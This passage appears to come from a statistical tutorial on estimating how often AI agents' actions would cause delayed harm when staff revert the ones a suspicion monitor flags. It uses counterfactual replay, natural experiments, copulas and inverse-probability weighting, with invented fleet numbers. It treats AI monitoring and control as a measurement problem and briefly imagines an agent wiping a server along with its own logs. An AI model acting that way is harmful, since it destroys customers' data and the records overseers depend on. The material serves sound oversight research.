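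Waymo's engineers simulated what the car would have done without the takeover, giving the driving software the car's position and speed just before the takeover and the recorded sensor data. They used the software version that had been in the car that day, because a newer version had already been improved using lessons from these events. They then checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded path of another road user.

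An overlap doesn't prove there would have been a collision. For example, the software might start braking for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the safety driver might take over and speed up again. The car behind had no need to slow down, so its recorded path appears to run into the simulated car, which keeps braking. For cases like this, Waymo replaced the other driver's recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid collisions.

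More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact. Even so, 27 of the 47 contacts Schwall and colleagues report occurred only in simulation, so a count of real contacts would have missed more than half of them. In two of the other 20, the simulated outcome was worse than the real one. The most severe of the 47 was a simulated collision.

When a driver takes over from an automated driving system, that on its own is weak evidence that harm was coming. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), by the US Department of Transportation centre HASS COE, found that drivers initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements that companies reported to California for 2022 and 2023. Some of these drivers were just being cautious. Only 4% of the reports gave a distinct description of what had happened.

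Waymo's results depend on its model of other people. In one simulation, a car driving the wrong way hits the stationary Waymo at 29 mph. This assumes that the other driver, whom Waymo judged to be impaired or tired, would not have tried to swerve. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive, and note that they can miss real collisions and produce false ones. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that neither simulation nor real driving is sufficient on its own. Waymo also tests cars on closed courses to check assumptions in the simulator, such as how hard the car can brake. A company that replays agents' actions could similarly check its replays against the 200 high-score actions that stayed in place, since it knows which of them caused harm.

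Later work has replaced Waymo's single predicted reaction with a range of possible ones. In *Fractional Collisions*, Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) simulate how an encounter would end for each of many reaction times, then weight the results by how common each reaction time is. One encounter might count as 0.2 of an injury collision and 0.3 of a collision with only property damage. On more than 300 reconstructed collisions and near-collisions, the method predicted a total number of collisions within 1% of the real one. This is encouraging for estimating rates, although errors in individual cases could have cancelled out.

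The choice of simulated people can determine the result. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which a simulated driver followed a lead car that braked. No collisions occurred because the standard driver model keeps such a large gap, so the main experiment included drivers ranging from timid to aggressive. Anyone who adds simulated users to an agent replay could make the same mistake by having those users check every change the agent makes.

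Waymo's case differs from that of AI agents mainly in how much time has to be predicted. Waymo had to predict only the first few seconds after a takeover, while a company that wants a 90-day rate for its agents would need to predict three months of decisions by employees, customers and attackers. Schwall and colleagues describe modelling people over long periods as challenging.

### Using accidents of timing

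Sometimes a dangerous-looking action stays in place for a reason unrelated to how dangerous it is. The company can then observe its real consequences.

Suppose the invented company's monitor breaks down for five days, and during that time its agents execute 50 more actions that the repaired monitor later gives high scores. Nobody reverts them, and 12 cause harm by day 90. On ordinary days staff would have reverted about 40 of the 50 and left 10. About 20% of the actions they leave cause harm, so those 10 account for 2 of the 12 harms. The other 10 harms came from the 40 that staff would have reverted, so $q$ is about 25% and the rate without reversal is 3.3%. With so few cases, the 95% interval for $q$ runs from about 11% to 43%, so the rate could be from 2.2% to 4.7%.

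This works only under certain conditions:

- The breakdown must be unrelated to the risk of the actions. If a runaway agent overloaded the monitor, the actions in those five days were probably worse than usual.
- The breakdown must affect harm only by preventing reversals. If the same fault also disabled the firewall, or if worried engineers watched the agents more closely, the comparison fails.
- Staff must not go back and revert the actions once the monitor is working. If they do, the data cover only the period before the clean-up.
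- The repaired monitor must score the actions using only what it would have known at the time.

Reviewers' workload also varies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that out of every 100 high-score actions, staff revert 90 on quiet days and 60 on busy days, and that the 100 actions lead to 2 harms on quiet days and 5 on busy days. The 30 additional actions left in place on busy days cause 3 additional harms, so their risk is 10%.

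That figure applies only to the actions that reviewers skip when they are short of time. The 60% that they revert even on busy days are probably more dangerous, and the comparison provides no information about them. The comparison also assumes that busy and quiet days bring the same mix of actions, which is false if reviewers are busy because a new model version keeps setting off the monitor. Finally, it assumes that busy reviewers never revert an action they would have left alone on a quiet day.

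### Leaving some actions in place on purpose

Deliberate randomisation removes the need to assume that an outage was unrelated to risk. The payments company Stripe has used it with suspected fraud. Stripe never learns whether a payment it blocks was fraudulent, and according to its abstract for a 2018 PyData talk, a new model trained only on unblocked payments would "forget" how to detect fraud.

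Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains Stripe's solution with made-up figures. The model would block 100,000 payments, but the company lets a random 5% through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so the company estimates that about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. In a refined version, a payment's chance of getting through falls as its fraud score rises, and each payment that gets through is weighted by one divided by that chance. The system logs the score, the chance, the original decision and the final decision.

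Manapat imagines a risk team that agrees to lose $10,000 a month to fraud in this way, and recommends spending most of it near the blocking threshold, where the model is least certain. This makes sense for improving a fraud model but works less well for estimating a harm rate. If an action had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being left in place and is left, it counts as 1,000 actions, so a single harm can greatly change the estimate.

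If the invented company left a random 5% of its 800 reverted actions in place, it would have 40 actions to watch. At a 20% risk, about 8 would cause harm, and the 95% interval for $q$ would run from 9% to 36%. The company would be knowingly allowing about eight harms to get a rather imprecise estimate of $q$.

This is the main ethical objection to such experiments. Stripe can cap its losses in advance and somebody can repay them, but an agent's action may expose the medical records of people who never agreed to take part. Once the company running the experiment has told its staff that an action looks dangerous, it would find it hard to justify leaving the action in place to get a better statistic.

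The objection has less force when staff can't review everything. If they have time for only 800 of the 1,000 high-score actions, 200 will stay in place regardless, and choosing those 200 by lottery adds no harm if the reviewers couldn't have chosen better. The lottery does add harm if they can recognise the worst cases at a glance. They could instead revert those cases first and draw lots only for the rest, but the estimate would then exclude the worst cases.

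A milder experiment delays the review instead of cancelling it. The company randomly assigns some actions to immediate review and others to review after, say, three or fourteen days. The experiment should include only actions that would do little damage at worst, that staff can still fully undo at the end of the delay, and that don't affect outsiders. Changing a label in an internal tracker might qualify, but sending an email or deleting a database would not. Someone other than the analyst should approve the list of eligible actions beforehand.

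Staff must also be free to step in early if something starts to go wrong. Each early intervention is a reversal that depends on risk, so the analyst should count it as a separate outcome, not as ordinary censoring. Even if nobody intervenes, a fourteen-day delay shows only the harm that low-severity actions cause within fourteen days. For actions too dangerous to include, the analyst has to estimate the risk from replay, accidental outages, or assumptions.

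## Checking for dependence, and what the data cannot show

Tracing users and replaying actions take time and money, so a company can first search its existing logs for signs that the actions it lost differed from the ones it kept. Four checks can find dependence on recorded factors, such as suspicion scores, but not on unrecorded ones.

### Four checks on the logs

The first step is to count the losses by cause and score. The counts below come from the extended version of the invented fleet, in which users also abandoned 900 low-score actions on day 1.

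| How follow-up ended (invented data) | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Reverted on day 1 | 0 | 800 |
| Abandoned on day 1 | 900 | 0 |
| Harm seen by day 90 | 81 | 40 |
| Unharmed at day 90 | 8,019 | 160 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 |

Staff reverted 80% of the high-score actions and no low-score ones. Users abandoned 10% of the low-score actions and no high-score ones. Both kinds of loss depend on the score, but they need separate rows because staff and users made their decisions for different reasons. Equal loss rates in the two columns would mean that losses were unrelated to the score.

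The end of the study also needs its own row, because it is usually the least worrying reason for losing a case. In *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter for Marginal Survival Inference*, Zhang, Jung and Nam (2026) reanalysed an HIV trial in which 381 of 1,054 patients withdrew early and 389 reached the end of the study without the outcome of interest. They merged the two groups, so their estimate of how strongly censoring depends on illness mixes people who may have left because they were getting worse with people who reached the end of the study.

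Next, the analyst can plot how long follow-up lasts in each group, using the Kaplan–Meier method with the two outcomes swapped, so that a loss counts as the event and a harm counts as censoring. In the extended fleet, the curve for high-score actions falls to 20% on day 1 and then stays flat, and the curve for low-score actions falls to 90%. If two curves coincide, the groups lost cases at the same pace, so pooling them can't be what biases the estimate.

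The shape of a curve also gives clues about the cause. A vertical drop on day 30 suggests a deletion rule, and a slow decline suggests many individual decisions. If the decline begins when the first complaints arrive, reviewers may be reacting to early signs of harm. This pattern is the most worrying because the losses would then depend on how the actions are turning out.

The third check is a regression of reversal on the score history. The analyst makes one row for each day that an action stays in place and records whether staff reverted it that day. A logistic regression estimates how the odds of reversal depend on the latest score, the highest score so far, the age of the action and anything else in the log. The predictors must date from before the reversal. If the latest score predicts reversal and the original score doesn't, any later adjustment has to use the whole history.

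With only two score bands, this regression would fail on the invented fleet. Staff never reverted a low-score action, so the estimated odds ratio is infinite. Software will typically print a warning or a very large coefficient and standard error.

A variable that predicts reversal causes bias only if it also predicts harm. If reviewers revert twice as many actions on Mondays as on Tuesdays, but Monday's actions are no riskier, the regression will find a strong effect of weekday that does not bias the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The analyst should therefore run a second regression, of harm on the same variables, among the actions left in place. In the fleet, the score clearly predicts both reversal and harm. Among the actions left in place, 20% of the high-score ones caused harm, compared with 1% of the low-score ones.

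Finally, the analyst estimates the harm rate within each score band and averages the results, weighting each band by its size. For the original fleet, this raises the estimated rate without reversal from 1.4% to 2.9%, so the pooled estimate mixed groups with different risks and different chances of reversal. If the estimate changes again when the analyst splits the high-score band, two bands were too coarse.

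An estimate that doesn't change when stratified by monitor score is much harder to interpret. Suppose the scores are no better than random numbers, so reviewers ignore them and decide what to revert by reading the code. They revert 8% of the actions in each band, 720 with low scores and 80 with high ones. Of the remaining actions, 1.4% in each band cause harm, or about 130 in total. The loss rates are equal, the follow-up curves coincide, the regression shows no association, and stratifying leaves the estimate at 1.4%. But the reviewers are good at spotting harmful actions, and half of the 800 they reverted would have caused harm. The true rate without reversal is (130 + 400)/10,000, or 5.3%.

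*Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (Komiyama and Matsuda, 2026) describes the medical version, in which a patient's health gets worse without anyone recording it, which makes the patient more likely both to drop out and to die soon.

### Tsiatis's theorem

A better test of the same data wouldn't solve this problem. *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) considers animals exposed to several causes of death. Each animal has a potential age at death from each cause, which is the age at which it would die if that cause were the only one. An experiment reveals only the earliest of these ages and its cause. Harm and censoring have the same structure, because the analyst sees only whichever comes first.

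Tsiatis proved that a model with independent times can reproduce any such set of observations exactly. The proof constructs the model. Let $h(t)$ be the rate at which cases still under observation cause harm at time $t$, and let $g(t)$ be the rate at which they leave follow-up. Both are observable. Now imagine a second population in which the time to harm has hazard $h(t)$, the time to censoring has hazard $g(t)$, and the two are independent. The share of this population still under observation at time $t$ is

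$$\exp\left(-\int_0^t \bigl[h(x)+g(x)\bigr]\,dx\right),$$

which is also the share in the real one. Since the same share remains at every moment, and harms and losses occur among them at the same rates, the two populations produce identical data.

In the imaginary population, the chance of getting past time $t$ without harm is $\exp(-\int_0^t h(x)\,dx)$, which is the curve the Kaplan–Meier method estimates. The Kaplan–Meier curve therefore corresponds to a model in which harm and censoring are independent and which fits the data perfectly, however strongly the two depend on each other in reality.

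The true curve can be very different. In Tsiatis's own example, the chance of escaping the first cause of death until age $t_1$ and the second until age $t_2$ is

$$\exp(-0.1\,t_1-0.2\,t_2-\delta\,t_1t_2),$$

where $\delta$ controls the dependence. If the first cause were the only one, 61% of the animals would survive to age 5, whatever the value of $\delta$. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 47% if $\delta$ were 0.02 and 17% if it were 0.1, even with unlimited data.

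Researchers at the time sometimes assumed independence, calculated how many deaths of each kind to expect, and treated a match with the observed numbers as support for the assumption. Tsiatis pointed out that a match is not evidence of independence, because an independent model can always produce one. *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom, 2013) reports that Cox had noticed a version of the problem in the 1950s and that Crowder later called it the field's "identifiability crisis".

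Times recorded in whole units, such as days, are a partial exception. *A non-parametric test for testing independence between time to failure and cause* (2021) notes that Crowder found conditions under which the difficulty disappears for such data and proposed a test of independence. This doesn't help with the invented fleet, even though agent logs often record only dates.

### A proof by counting

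For the fleet, we can prove the point without calculus. Let $k$ be the number of the 800 reverted actions that would have caused harm by day 90 if staff had left them in place. The log contains 800 reversals on day 1, 130 later harms with their dates, and 9,070 actions still unharmed on day 90. All of these entries would be the same if $k$ were 0, 800 or anything in between, because each reversal came before the harm it might have prevented. The data therefore fit every value of $k$ equally well. The rate without reversal is

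$$\frac{130+k}{10{,}000},$$

which can be anything from 1.3% to 9.3%. These two extremes are the worst-case bounds.

$k$ is about 11 if censoring is independent, and 160 if it is conditionally independent given the score. The log is equally consistent with both. Splitting the fleet by score doesn't narrow the range, because all 800 missing outcomes are in the high-score group. Preferring 2.9% to 1.4% therefore rests on a sensible judgement that the data can't confirm, namely that reverted actions probably resemble other high-score actions more than they resemble the fleet as a whole.

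A larger fleet wouldn't help either. With a million actions of the same kind, the company could estimate very precisely the share that staff reverted and the risk among the others, but it would know no more about $q$, the share of reverted actions that would have caused harm. In *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis*, Wang, Frauen and colleagues (2025) split average survival times in clinical trials into a part for patients whose survival times are known and a part for those who dropped out. They conclude that even an infinitely large sample cannot reveal the second part.

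### Assuming a strength of dependence

The analyst can instead assume a strength of dependence and calculate the harm rate that follows. When all the reversals fall on one day, one number is enough. The odds of harm are the number of actions that cause harm divided by the number that don't, or 130/9,070 for the actions left in place. The odds ratio says how many times higher the odds would have been for the reverted actions had they stayed in place:

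$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\text{odds ratio}\times\frac{130}{9{,}070}.$$

| Assumed odds ratio (invented data) | Reverted actions that would have caused harm | Harm rate without reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| About 17 | 20% | 2.9% |
| About 38 | 35% | 4.1% |

We should expect a large odds ratio if reviewers mostly revert actions with high scores, because among the actions left in place, the odds of harm are about 25 times higher for high scores than for low ones. An odds ratio of 17 may look extreme, and someone trying to choose a moderate value might pick 2 instead, which gives a rate of only 1.5%.

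A plausible odds ratio is easier to choose after allowing for the score. The 200 high-score actions left in place have odds of harm of 40/160. Relative to these, the reverted actions need an odds ratio of 1 to give an overall harm rate of 2.9%, and about 2.2 to give 4.1%. Reviewers may be able to judge whether the actions they reverted were twice as dangerous as others with similar scores, but they are unlikely to be able to choose between 17 and 38, the corresponding odds ratios when the score is ignored.

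Evidence from outside the log can also help. The five-day monitor outage in the previous section gave an estimate of 25% for $q$, with a 95% interval from 11% to 43%. This corresponds to an odds ratio of about 23, with an interval from 9 to 53, so an odds ratio of 1 would be hard to defend. (An alternative is to assume that reversal removes cases whose hazard is some multiple of the usual one, as in tipping-point analysis.)

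### Copulas

Real reversals are spread over many days, so a single two-way comparison isn't enough. The usual tool is a copula, a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. If $S_T(t)$ is the chance of getting past time $t$ without harm and $S_C(c)$ is the chance that follow-up would last beyond time $c$, a copula $A$ gives

$$\Pr(T>t,\;C>c)=A\bigl(S_T(t),S_C(c)\bigr).$$

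Independence corresponds to multiplying the two chances. Other copulas make early harms tend to go with early losses, or the reverse.

In 1995, Zheng and Klein introduced the copula-graphic estimator, which estimates the harm curve once the analyst has chosen a copula. *Estimating Copula and Test of Independence based on a generalized framework* (2013) restates their main results: under mild conditions any assumed continuous copula yields an estimate, and the independence copula yields exactly the Kaplan–Meier curve. The method therefore produces a curve for each copula the analyst might choose, and the data don't show which curve is right.

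For a large class of copulas there is an explicit formula, which Rivest and Wells derived in 2001. Each copula in the class has a generator, a decreasing function $\varphi$ that equals zero at 1. With $N$ actions at the start, and $d_j$ harms among the $n_j$ actions at risk at time $t_j$,

$$\hat S(t)=\varphi^{-1}\left(\sum_{t_j\le t}\left[\varphi\left(\frac{n_j-d_j}{N}\right)-\varphi\left(\frac{n_j}{N}\right)\right]\right).$$

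Setting $\varphi(u)=-\log u$ turns this into the Kaplan–Meier product. For the fleet, the sum simplifies to $\varphi(0.907)-\varphi(0.92)$, because 92% of the actions were under observation after the reversals and 90.7% remained unharmed and under observation at day 90.

Two common choices are the Clayton copula, with $\varphi(u)=(u^{-\theta}-1)/\theta$, and the Gumbel copula, with $\varphi(u)=(-\log u)^{\theta}$. Larger values of $\theta$ mean stronger dependence. Statisticians use Kendall's tau to compare the two. For two actions picked at random, tau is the chance that the one that would leave follow-up sooner would also cause harm sooner, minus the chance that it would cause harm later. Tau is 0 under independence and 1 when actions would always leave follow-up in the same order as they would cause harm.

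| Kendall's tau (invented data) | Rate with Clayton copula | Rate with Gumbel copula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 0.8 | 2.6% | 8.3% |

The choice of copula matters at least as much as the strength of dependence. In this form, the Gumbel copula ties the earliest losses closely to the earliest harms, while the Clayton copula mainly ties together the late ones. Only the early times matter here, because all the fleet's reversals happened on day 1, and harms by day 90 are early for a group in which most actions cause no harm. Some analysts apply copulas to the chance that an event has already happened instead of the chance that it hasn't. This reverses the roles of the two families, so anyone who reports "a Clayton copula with tau 0.5" needs to say which version they used.

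The assumed strength of the dependence can also change conclusions about treatments. In the HIV trial, Zhang and colleagues used a Clayton copula to compare a combination of two drugs with one drug alone. When they assumed independence, they estimated that the combination cut the hazard of serious decline or death by about 50%. With a tau of 0.8, the estimated reduction was about 31%.

### Can the data reveal the dependence after all?

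Czado and Van Keilegom (2021), in *Dependent censoring based on copulas*, showed that an analyst doesn't always have to choose the strength of dependence in advance, which seems to contradict Tsiatis. If the time to the event, the time to censoring and the copula each belong to a suitable family with a few adjustable parameters, the observed data determine all the parameters, including the strength of dependence. Suitable families for the times include the log-normal and the Weibull, both standard distributions for waiting times.

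The two results are compatible because Tsiatis made no assumption about the shape of the curves. Suppose the data come from log-normal times that depend on each other. By Tsiatis's theorem, some independent model produces the same data, but its times won't follow log-normal curves. An analyst who assumes log-normal times has ruled out that model before looking at the data. Any departure from the expected shape then counts as evidence of dependence, even though the times might not have been log-normal in the first place.

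Czado and Van Keilegom, for example, applied their method to 1,549 patients with pancreatic cancer, of whom 777 died of it and 772 were still alive or had died of something else. Models with a Gumbel copula fitted better than models with independence by more than 100 units of log-likelihood, which would normally be overwhelming evidence against independence. But the independent models they tested also assumed log-normal or Weibull curves. The result is therefore strong evidence against independence combined with those curves, but no evidence against independence alone, since an independent model with freely shaped curves would match the observed pattern of deaths and censoring.

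They consider the loss of flexibility acceptable because analysts often have no idea how strong the dependence is. That is reasonable if earlier studies with nearly complete follow-up have established the shape of the curve. It is harder to accept for delayed harm from AI agents, where a company may have data on only 130 harms and no long record from earlier fleets.

The method can be inaccurate even when the assumed shape is right. In Czado and Van Keilegom's simulations with the Frank copula, a common choice, the true tau was 0.2, but the average estimate was 0.35 with 200 cases and still 0.33 with 1,000. Stronger dependence was easier to estimate. Zhang and colleagues tried maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting such models, on simulated data in which the event and censoring were independent. The estimated tau was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.89 that excluded the true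 value of zero. Their alternative method, which matches averages and variances instead, gave 0.005, which is much closer. But they tested it on data that followed the assumed curves, so the result is little evidence of how well it works when the curves are wrong.

Most agent actions never cause harm, so ordinary log-normal and Weibull models fit poorly because they assume that every case eventually has the event. Delhelle and Van Keilegom (2024), in *Copula based dependent censoring in cure models*, extended the approach to populations in which some cases never have the event, and *Copula based dependent censoring in cure models with covariates* (2026) added recorded characteristics such as age. These models suit delayed harm better, but the same distribution shapes have to be used to estimate both how many cases will never have the event and how strongly censoring depends on risk.

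Gueye, Helali and Wade (2026), in *Max-Stable Survival Copulas under Dependent Censoring*, studied models in which one shock can cause the event and end follow-up at the same moment. For example, an agent might wipe a server that holds both a customer's files and the agent's own logs. If the company records such cases separately, the data determine the strength of dependence within these models. If it files them with ordinary harms, the data give only a range for that strength. The paper also gives a test of whether the time when observation ends is unrelated to whether it ended in an event or a loss. Failing the test rules out the models they studied, but passing it doesn't show how strong the dependence is. The invented fleet would fail, because every reversal happened on day 1 and every harm came later. The company would still know nothing about $q$.

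Other researchers look for variables that affect only one of the two times. Reviewers' workload, used earlier to compare busy and quiet days, is a candidate. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) argues that nobody can test any restriction strong enough to give a more informative answer. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026), however, uses two variables, each allowed to affect only one of the times, and derives further predictions that the data could contradict. Data that agree with those predictions still don't prove that workload has no effect on harm.

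Van Keilegom has since also taken a more cautious approach. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom, 2025) makes no assumption about how censoring depends on the event. It still assumes a formula linking patients' characteristics to the chance of the event by a chosen date. Because it does not assume a copula, it gives a range for each effect instead of a single estimate.

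## Reweighting with the monitor's suspicion scores

An analyst who wants a single estimate of the harm rate without reversal, instead of a range, has to assume something about the reverted actions. A natural assumption is that a reverted action was as dangerous as the actions with the same suspicion score that stayed in place. Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting (IPCW) uses this assumption to estimate the harm rate. It gives more weight to followed cases that were less likely to remain under follow-up, so the few high-score actions left in place also represent the many that staff reverted.

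### Origins in AIDS research

James Robins developed the method in the early 1990s, partly with Andrea Rotnitzky, in work on AIDS. *Correcting for noncompliance and dependent censoring in an AIDS clinical trial* (Robins and Finkelstein, 2000) applied it to a trial of two drugs for preventing a type of pneumonia. Patients assigned to bactrim, one of the two drugs, went significantly longer before getting pneumonia, but the standard comparison found no significant difference in survival (p = 0.32). A large fraction of the patients had stopped their assigned drug or switched to the other one.

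Robins and Finkelstein treated each patient as censored when they first stopped or switched treatment. They then reweighted the remaining patients using health measurements taken during the trial, and found evidence that bactrim improved survival.

A patient who switches drugs is much like a reverted action. Researchers can see how long the patient lives after switching, but not how long the patient would have lived on the original drug.

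### The assumption and the weight

IPCW assumes that among cases with the same score history, reversal is unrelated to future harm. Suppose two actions are still in place on day 12 and have had identical scores every day so far. If a reviewer reverts one and leaves the other, the choice must not help predict which would have caused harm.

Lok, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation of the Cumulative Incidence Function*, state the medical version. A patient's chance of leaving at a given moment may depend on anything measured up to then, but not on the time of the future event or on anything unmeasured. Writing $\bar X_k$ for everything recorded about an action by day $k$, the assumption for actions still unharmed and in place is

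$$\Pr(\text{lost on day }k\mid \bar X_k,\,T)=\Pr(\text{lost on day }k\mid \bar X_k).$$

This is conditionally independent censoring applied one day at a time. As with the earlier versions, the data can't confirm it.

Let $\hat p_{ik}$ be the estimated chance of losing action $i$ on day $k$. To remain in view after day $t$, the action has to avoid being lost on day 1, then on day 2, and so on, so its chance of remaining is the product of the daily chances. The weight is the inverse of that product:

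$$W_i(t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{1}{1-\hat p_{ik}}.$$

Lok and colleagues describe the effect as redistribution. Every case starts with a weight of 1, and when a case is lost, the remaining similar cases share its weight.

To see why this gives the right answer, let $G(t\mid X)$ be the chance that a case with record $X$ remains under follow-up to time $t$, and $S(t\mid X)$ its chance of being unharmed at that time. For simplicity, suppose the record is fixed at the start. If censoring is independent of harm given the record, the chance that a case is both unharmed and still under follow-up is $S(t\mid X)\times G(t\mid X)$. Weighting each such case by $1/G(t\mid X)$ cancels $G(t\mid X)$, and averaging $S(t\mid X)$ over all records gives $S(t)$. The cancellation requires $G(t\mid X)$ to be above zero for every kind of case, a condition called positivity. It fails if staff always revert actions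 of some kind.

### Reweighting the invented fleet

In the original invented fleet, staff reverted 800 of the 1,000 high-score actions and none of the low-score ones. A high-score action had a 20% chance of staying in place, so each one that stayed counts five times.

| Suspicion score (invented data) | Left in place | Chance of staying | Weight | Harms seen | Weighted harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
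| Low | 9,000 | 100% | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| High | 200 | 20% | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| All | 9,200 | | | 130 | 290 |

The estimated harm rate without reversal is

$$\frac{90+5\times 40}{10{,}000}=2.9\%.$$

Estimating the rate in each score band and averaging by band size, as before, gave the same 2.9%, because the two calculations are equivalent with two bands and a single day of reversals. Weighting is more useful when scores change or reversals are spread over many days, because dividing the actions into groups with identical histories would then leave very few in each group.

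The 95% interval is roughly 2.3% to 3.5%. Nearly 90% of the sampling variance comes from the 200 high-score actions left in place, because each harm among them adds five to the total. If the company had followed all 10,000 actions to day 90 and seen 290 harms, the interval would have been 2.6% to 3.2%.

The interval widens as staff revert more high-score actions. If they had left only 50 in place and 10 of those had caused harm, each of the 50 would count 20 times. The estimate would still be 2.9%, but the interval would run from about 1.8% to 4.0%.

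### When a score changes during follow-up

A monitor may raise an action's score as evidence comes in, so the starting score is often not enough for reweighting. In a separate invented example, 1,000 actions all start with the same low score. On day 10, customer complaints raise the scores of 100 of them, and staff revert 50 of the 100 that day. Of the 50 left in place, 10 cause harm before day 20. On day 20, staff revert 30 of the remaining 40, and 4 of the last 10 cause harm by day 90. The other 900 actions keep their low scores, and staff revert none of them. Of these, 9 cause harm, all after day 20.

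Suppose that on both occasions staff chose at random among the actions with raised scores. Such an action had a 50% chance of staying in place on day 10, so its weight rises to 2. It then had a 25% chance of staying in place on day 20, so its weight rises to 2 × 4 = 8.

| Group and period (invented data) | Harms seen | Weight | Harms represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised score, days 10 to 20 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
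| Raised score, after day 20 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Low score throughout | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| All | 23 | | 61 |

The estimated rate without reversal is 61 out of 1,000, or 6.1%. An analyst who has only the starting scores can't tell the 1,000 actions apart, and so has to weight all those still in place equally. This gives the ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimate of 2.5%.

In *Estimating treatment duration effects via clone-censor-weight*, Voinot, Simon-Tillaux and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of error in simulations. Simulated patients could stop a breast cancer drug early, partly because of measurements taken after treatment began. Weights based only on characteristics recorded at the start gave biased results. The bias remained even with 8,000 patients, because adding patients doesn't correct for measurements left out of the weights.

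### Estimating the weights

With real data, the analyst has to estimate the chance of reversal for many combinations of score and date. The usual procedure starts from the regression used earlier to check whether reversal depends on the score history:

1. Fit that logistic regression, with one row per action per day and loss as the outcome.
2. Use the regression to predict the chance of loss in each row. For each action, multiply together one minus each of these chances up to the day in question, and take the inverse.
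3. On each day when harm occurs, divide the total weight of the harmed actions by the total weight of the actions at risk, and multiply the surviving shares together as in the Kaplan–Meier method.

The regression might be

$$\log\frac{p_{ik}}{1-p_{ik}}=\alpha(k)+\beta_1\,(\text{latest score})+\beta_2\,(\text{highest score so far}),$$

where $\alpha(k)$ allows the chance of loss to change with the age of the action. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2025), in *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, make this term a smooth curve instead of estimating a separate value for every visit. Otherwise a day with no reversals, or only one, would produce an unreliable estimate.

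*Antiretroviral therapy as a risk factor for chronic kidney disease* shows how this works in people with HIV. The researchers divided follow-up into months and updated each person's blood and kidney measurements at the start of each month. They used a smooth curve for time but sorted the latest measurements into categories. Categories would also suit a company whose staff must review every action that scores above 0.8, because the chance of reversal would jump at that score and a straight line would miss the jump.

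The regression should also include any other variable that affects both reversal and harm. A variable that affects only reversal, such as the weekday in the earlier example, makes the weights vary more without removing any bias. Xuan and colleagues suggest adding variables one at a time and watching how the estimate changes. They also recommend deciding in advance which variables are likely to matter, instead of using the data to choose them.

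With only two score bands, the regression on the fleet has an infinite odds ratio, but this doesn't affect the weights. The predicted chance of reverting a low-score action is practically zero, so its weight is 1.

### A separate model for each cause of loss

Reviewers' reasons for reverting actions differ from users' reasons for abandoning sessions, so Lok and colleagues fit a separate model for each cause of censoring. When modelling one cause, they treat cases lost to any other cause as censored at the time of loss. They use Cox regression, which models the hazard in continuous time, but the same approach works with daily logistic regressions. The chance of remaining under observation is then the product of the chances of escaping each cause.

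To see what can go wrong with a single model, imagine equal numbers of actions with low, medium and high scores. Users abandon 20% of the low-score actions, staff revert 20% of the high-score ones, and the company loses none of the others. A logistic regression with a straight-line effect of score sees equal losses at both ends. It finds no effect of score and gives every action the same 13% chance of loss, so the weights change nothing. Two regressions would show that abandonment falls with the score and reversal rises. (Using score bands in a single regression would also fix this example, but the result would be harder to check against what staff and users actually do.)

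In the extended invented fleet, where users abandoned 900 of the 9,000 low-score actions, each low-score action still in view has a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11. The weighted total is

$$1.11\times 81+5\times 40=290,$$

which gives 2.9% again. This assumes that the abandoned actions were as safe as other low-score actions, which the traced sample described earlier contradicts. Weighting by score can't correct that difference, so the analyst still needs the traced cases to reach the earlier figure of 3.2%.

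To estimate the harm rate under current oversight, the analyst needs weights for abandonment but not for reversal. If reversal fully prevents harm, the 800 reverted actions stay in the data as actions that caused no harm.

Voinot and colleagues tested separate models for stopping treatment and dropping out of the study on simulated patients who could do either. Correcting only for stopping led to bias, which grew as dropout depended more on the patient's prognosis. The separate models gave the right answer on average. A single logistic regression often did reasonably well, but a single piecewise exponential model, another common type, was consistently biased. The comparison somewhat favours separate models because they matched how the simulation generated the data. Voinot and colleagues also warn that multiplying separately estimated probabilities can produce extreme weights.

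### Ways of using the weights

The analyst can turn the weights into a harm rate in several ways. *Weighting Scheme and Construction in IPCW Survival Estimation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares six that use the same estimates of the chance of remaining in view.

Two of them use changing weights, so an action counts for more the longer it stays in place. In the weighted product-limit method, the analyst divides the weighted harms by the weighted number at risk at each harm time, then multiplies the surviving shares, as in step 3 above. In the weighted average, the analyst adds up the day's weights for all cases still unharmed and in view on a given day, then divides by the original number of cases.

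With fixed weights, each observed harm keeps the weight it had on the day it occurred. Adding up these weights and dividing by the original number of cases gives the harm rate directly. Chen and colleagues show that the product-limit version of this method gives the same curve as this average, apart from a convention about exactly when the curve drops.

The remaining two methods also use fixed weights, but they estimate the share of cases unharmed at time $t$ from the harms observed after $t$. This works only if follow-up is long enough for harm to occur in every case.

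In the example with rising scores, the first four methods all give 6.1%. The two that count later harms give a 90-day rate of 100%. The company observes no harm after day 90, so these two methods assume that every action has caused harm by then. They are unsuitable for delayed harm because most actions never cause any.

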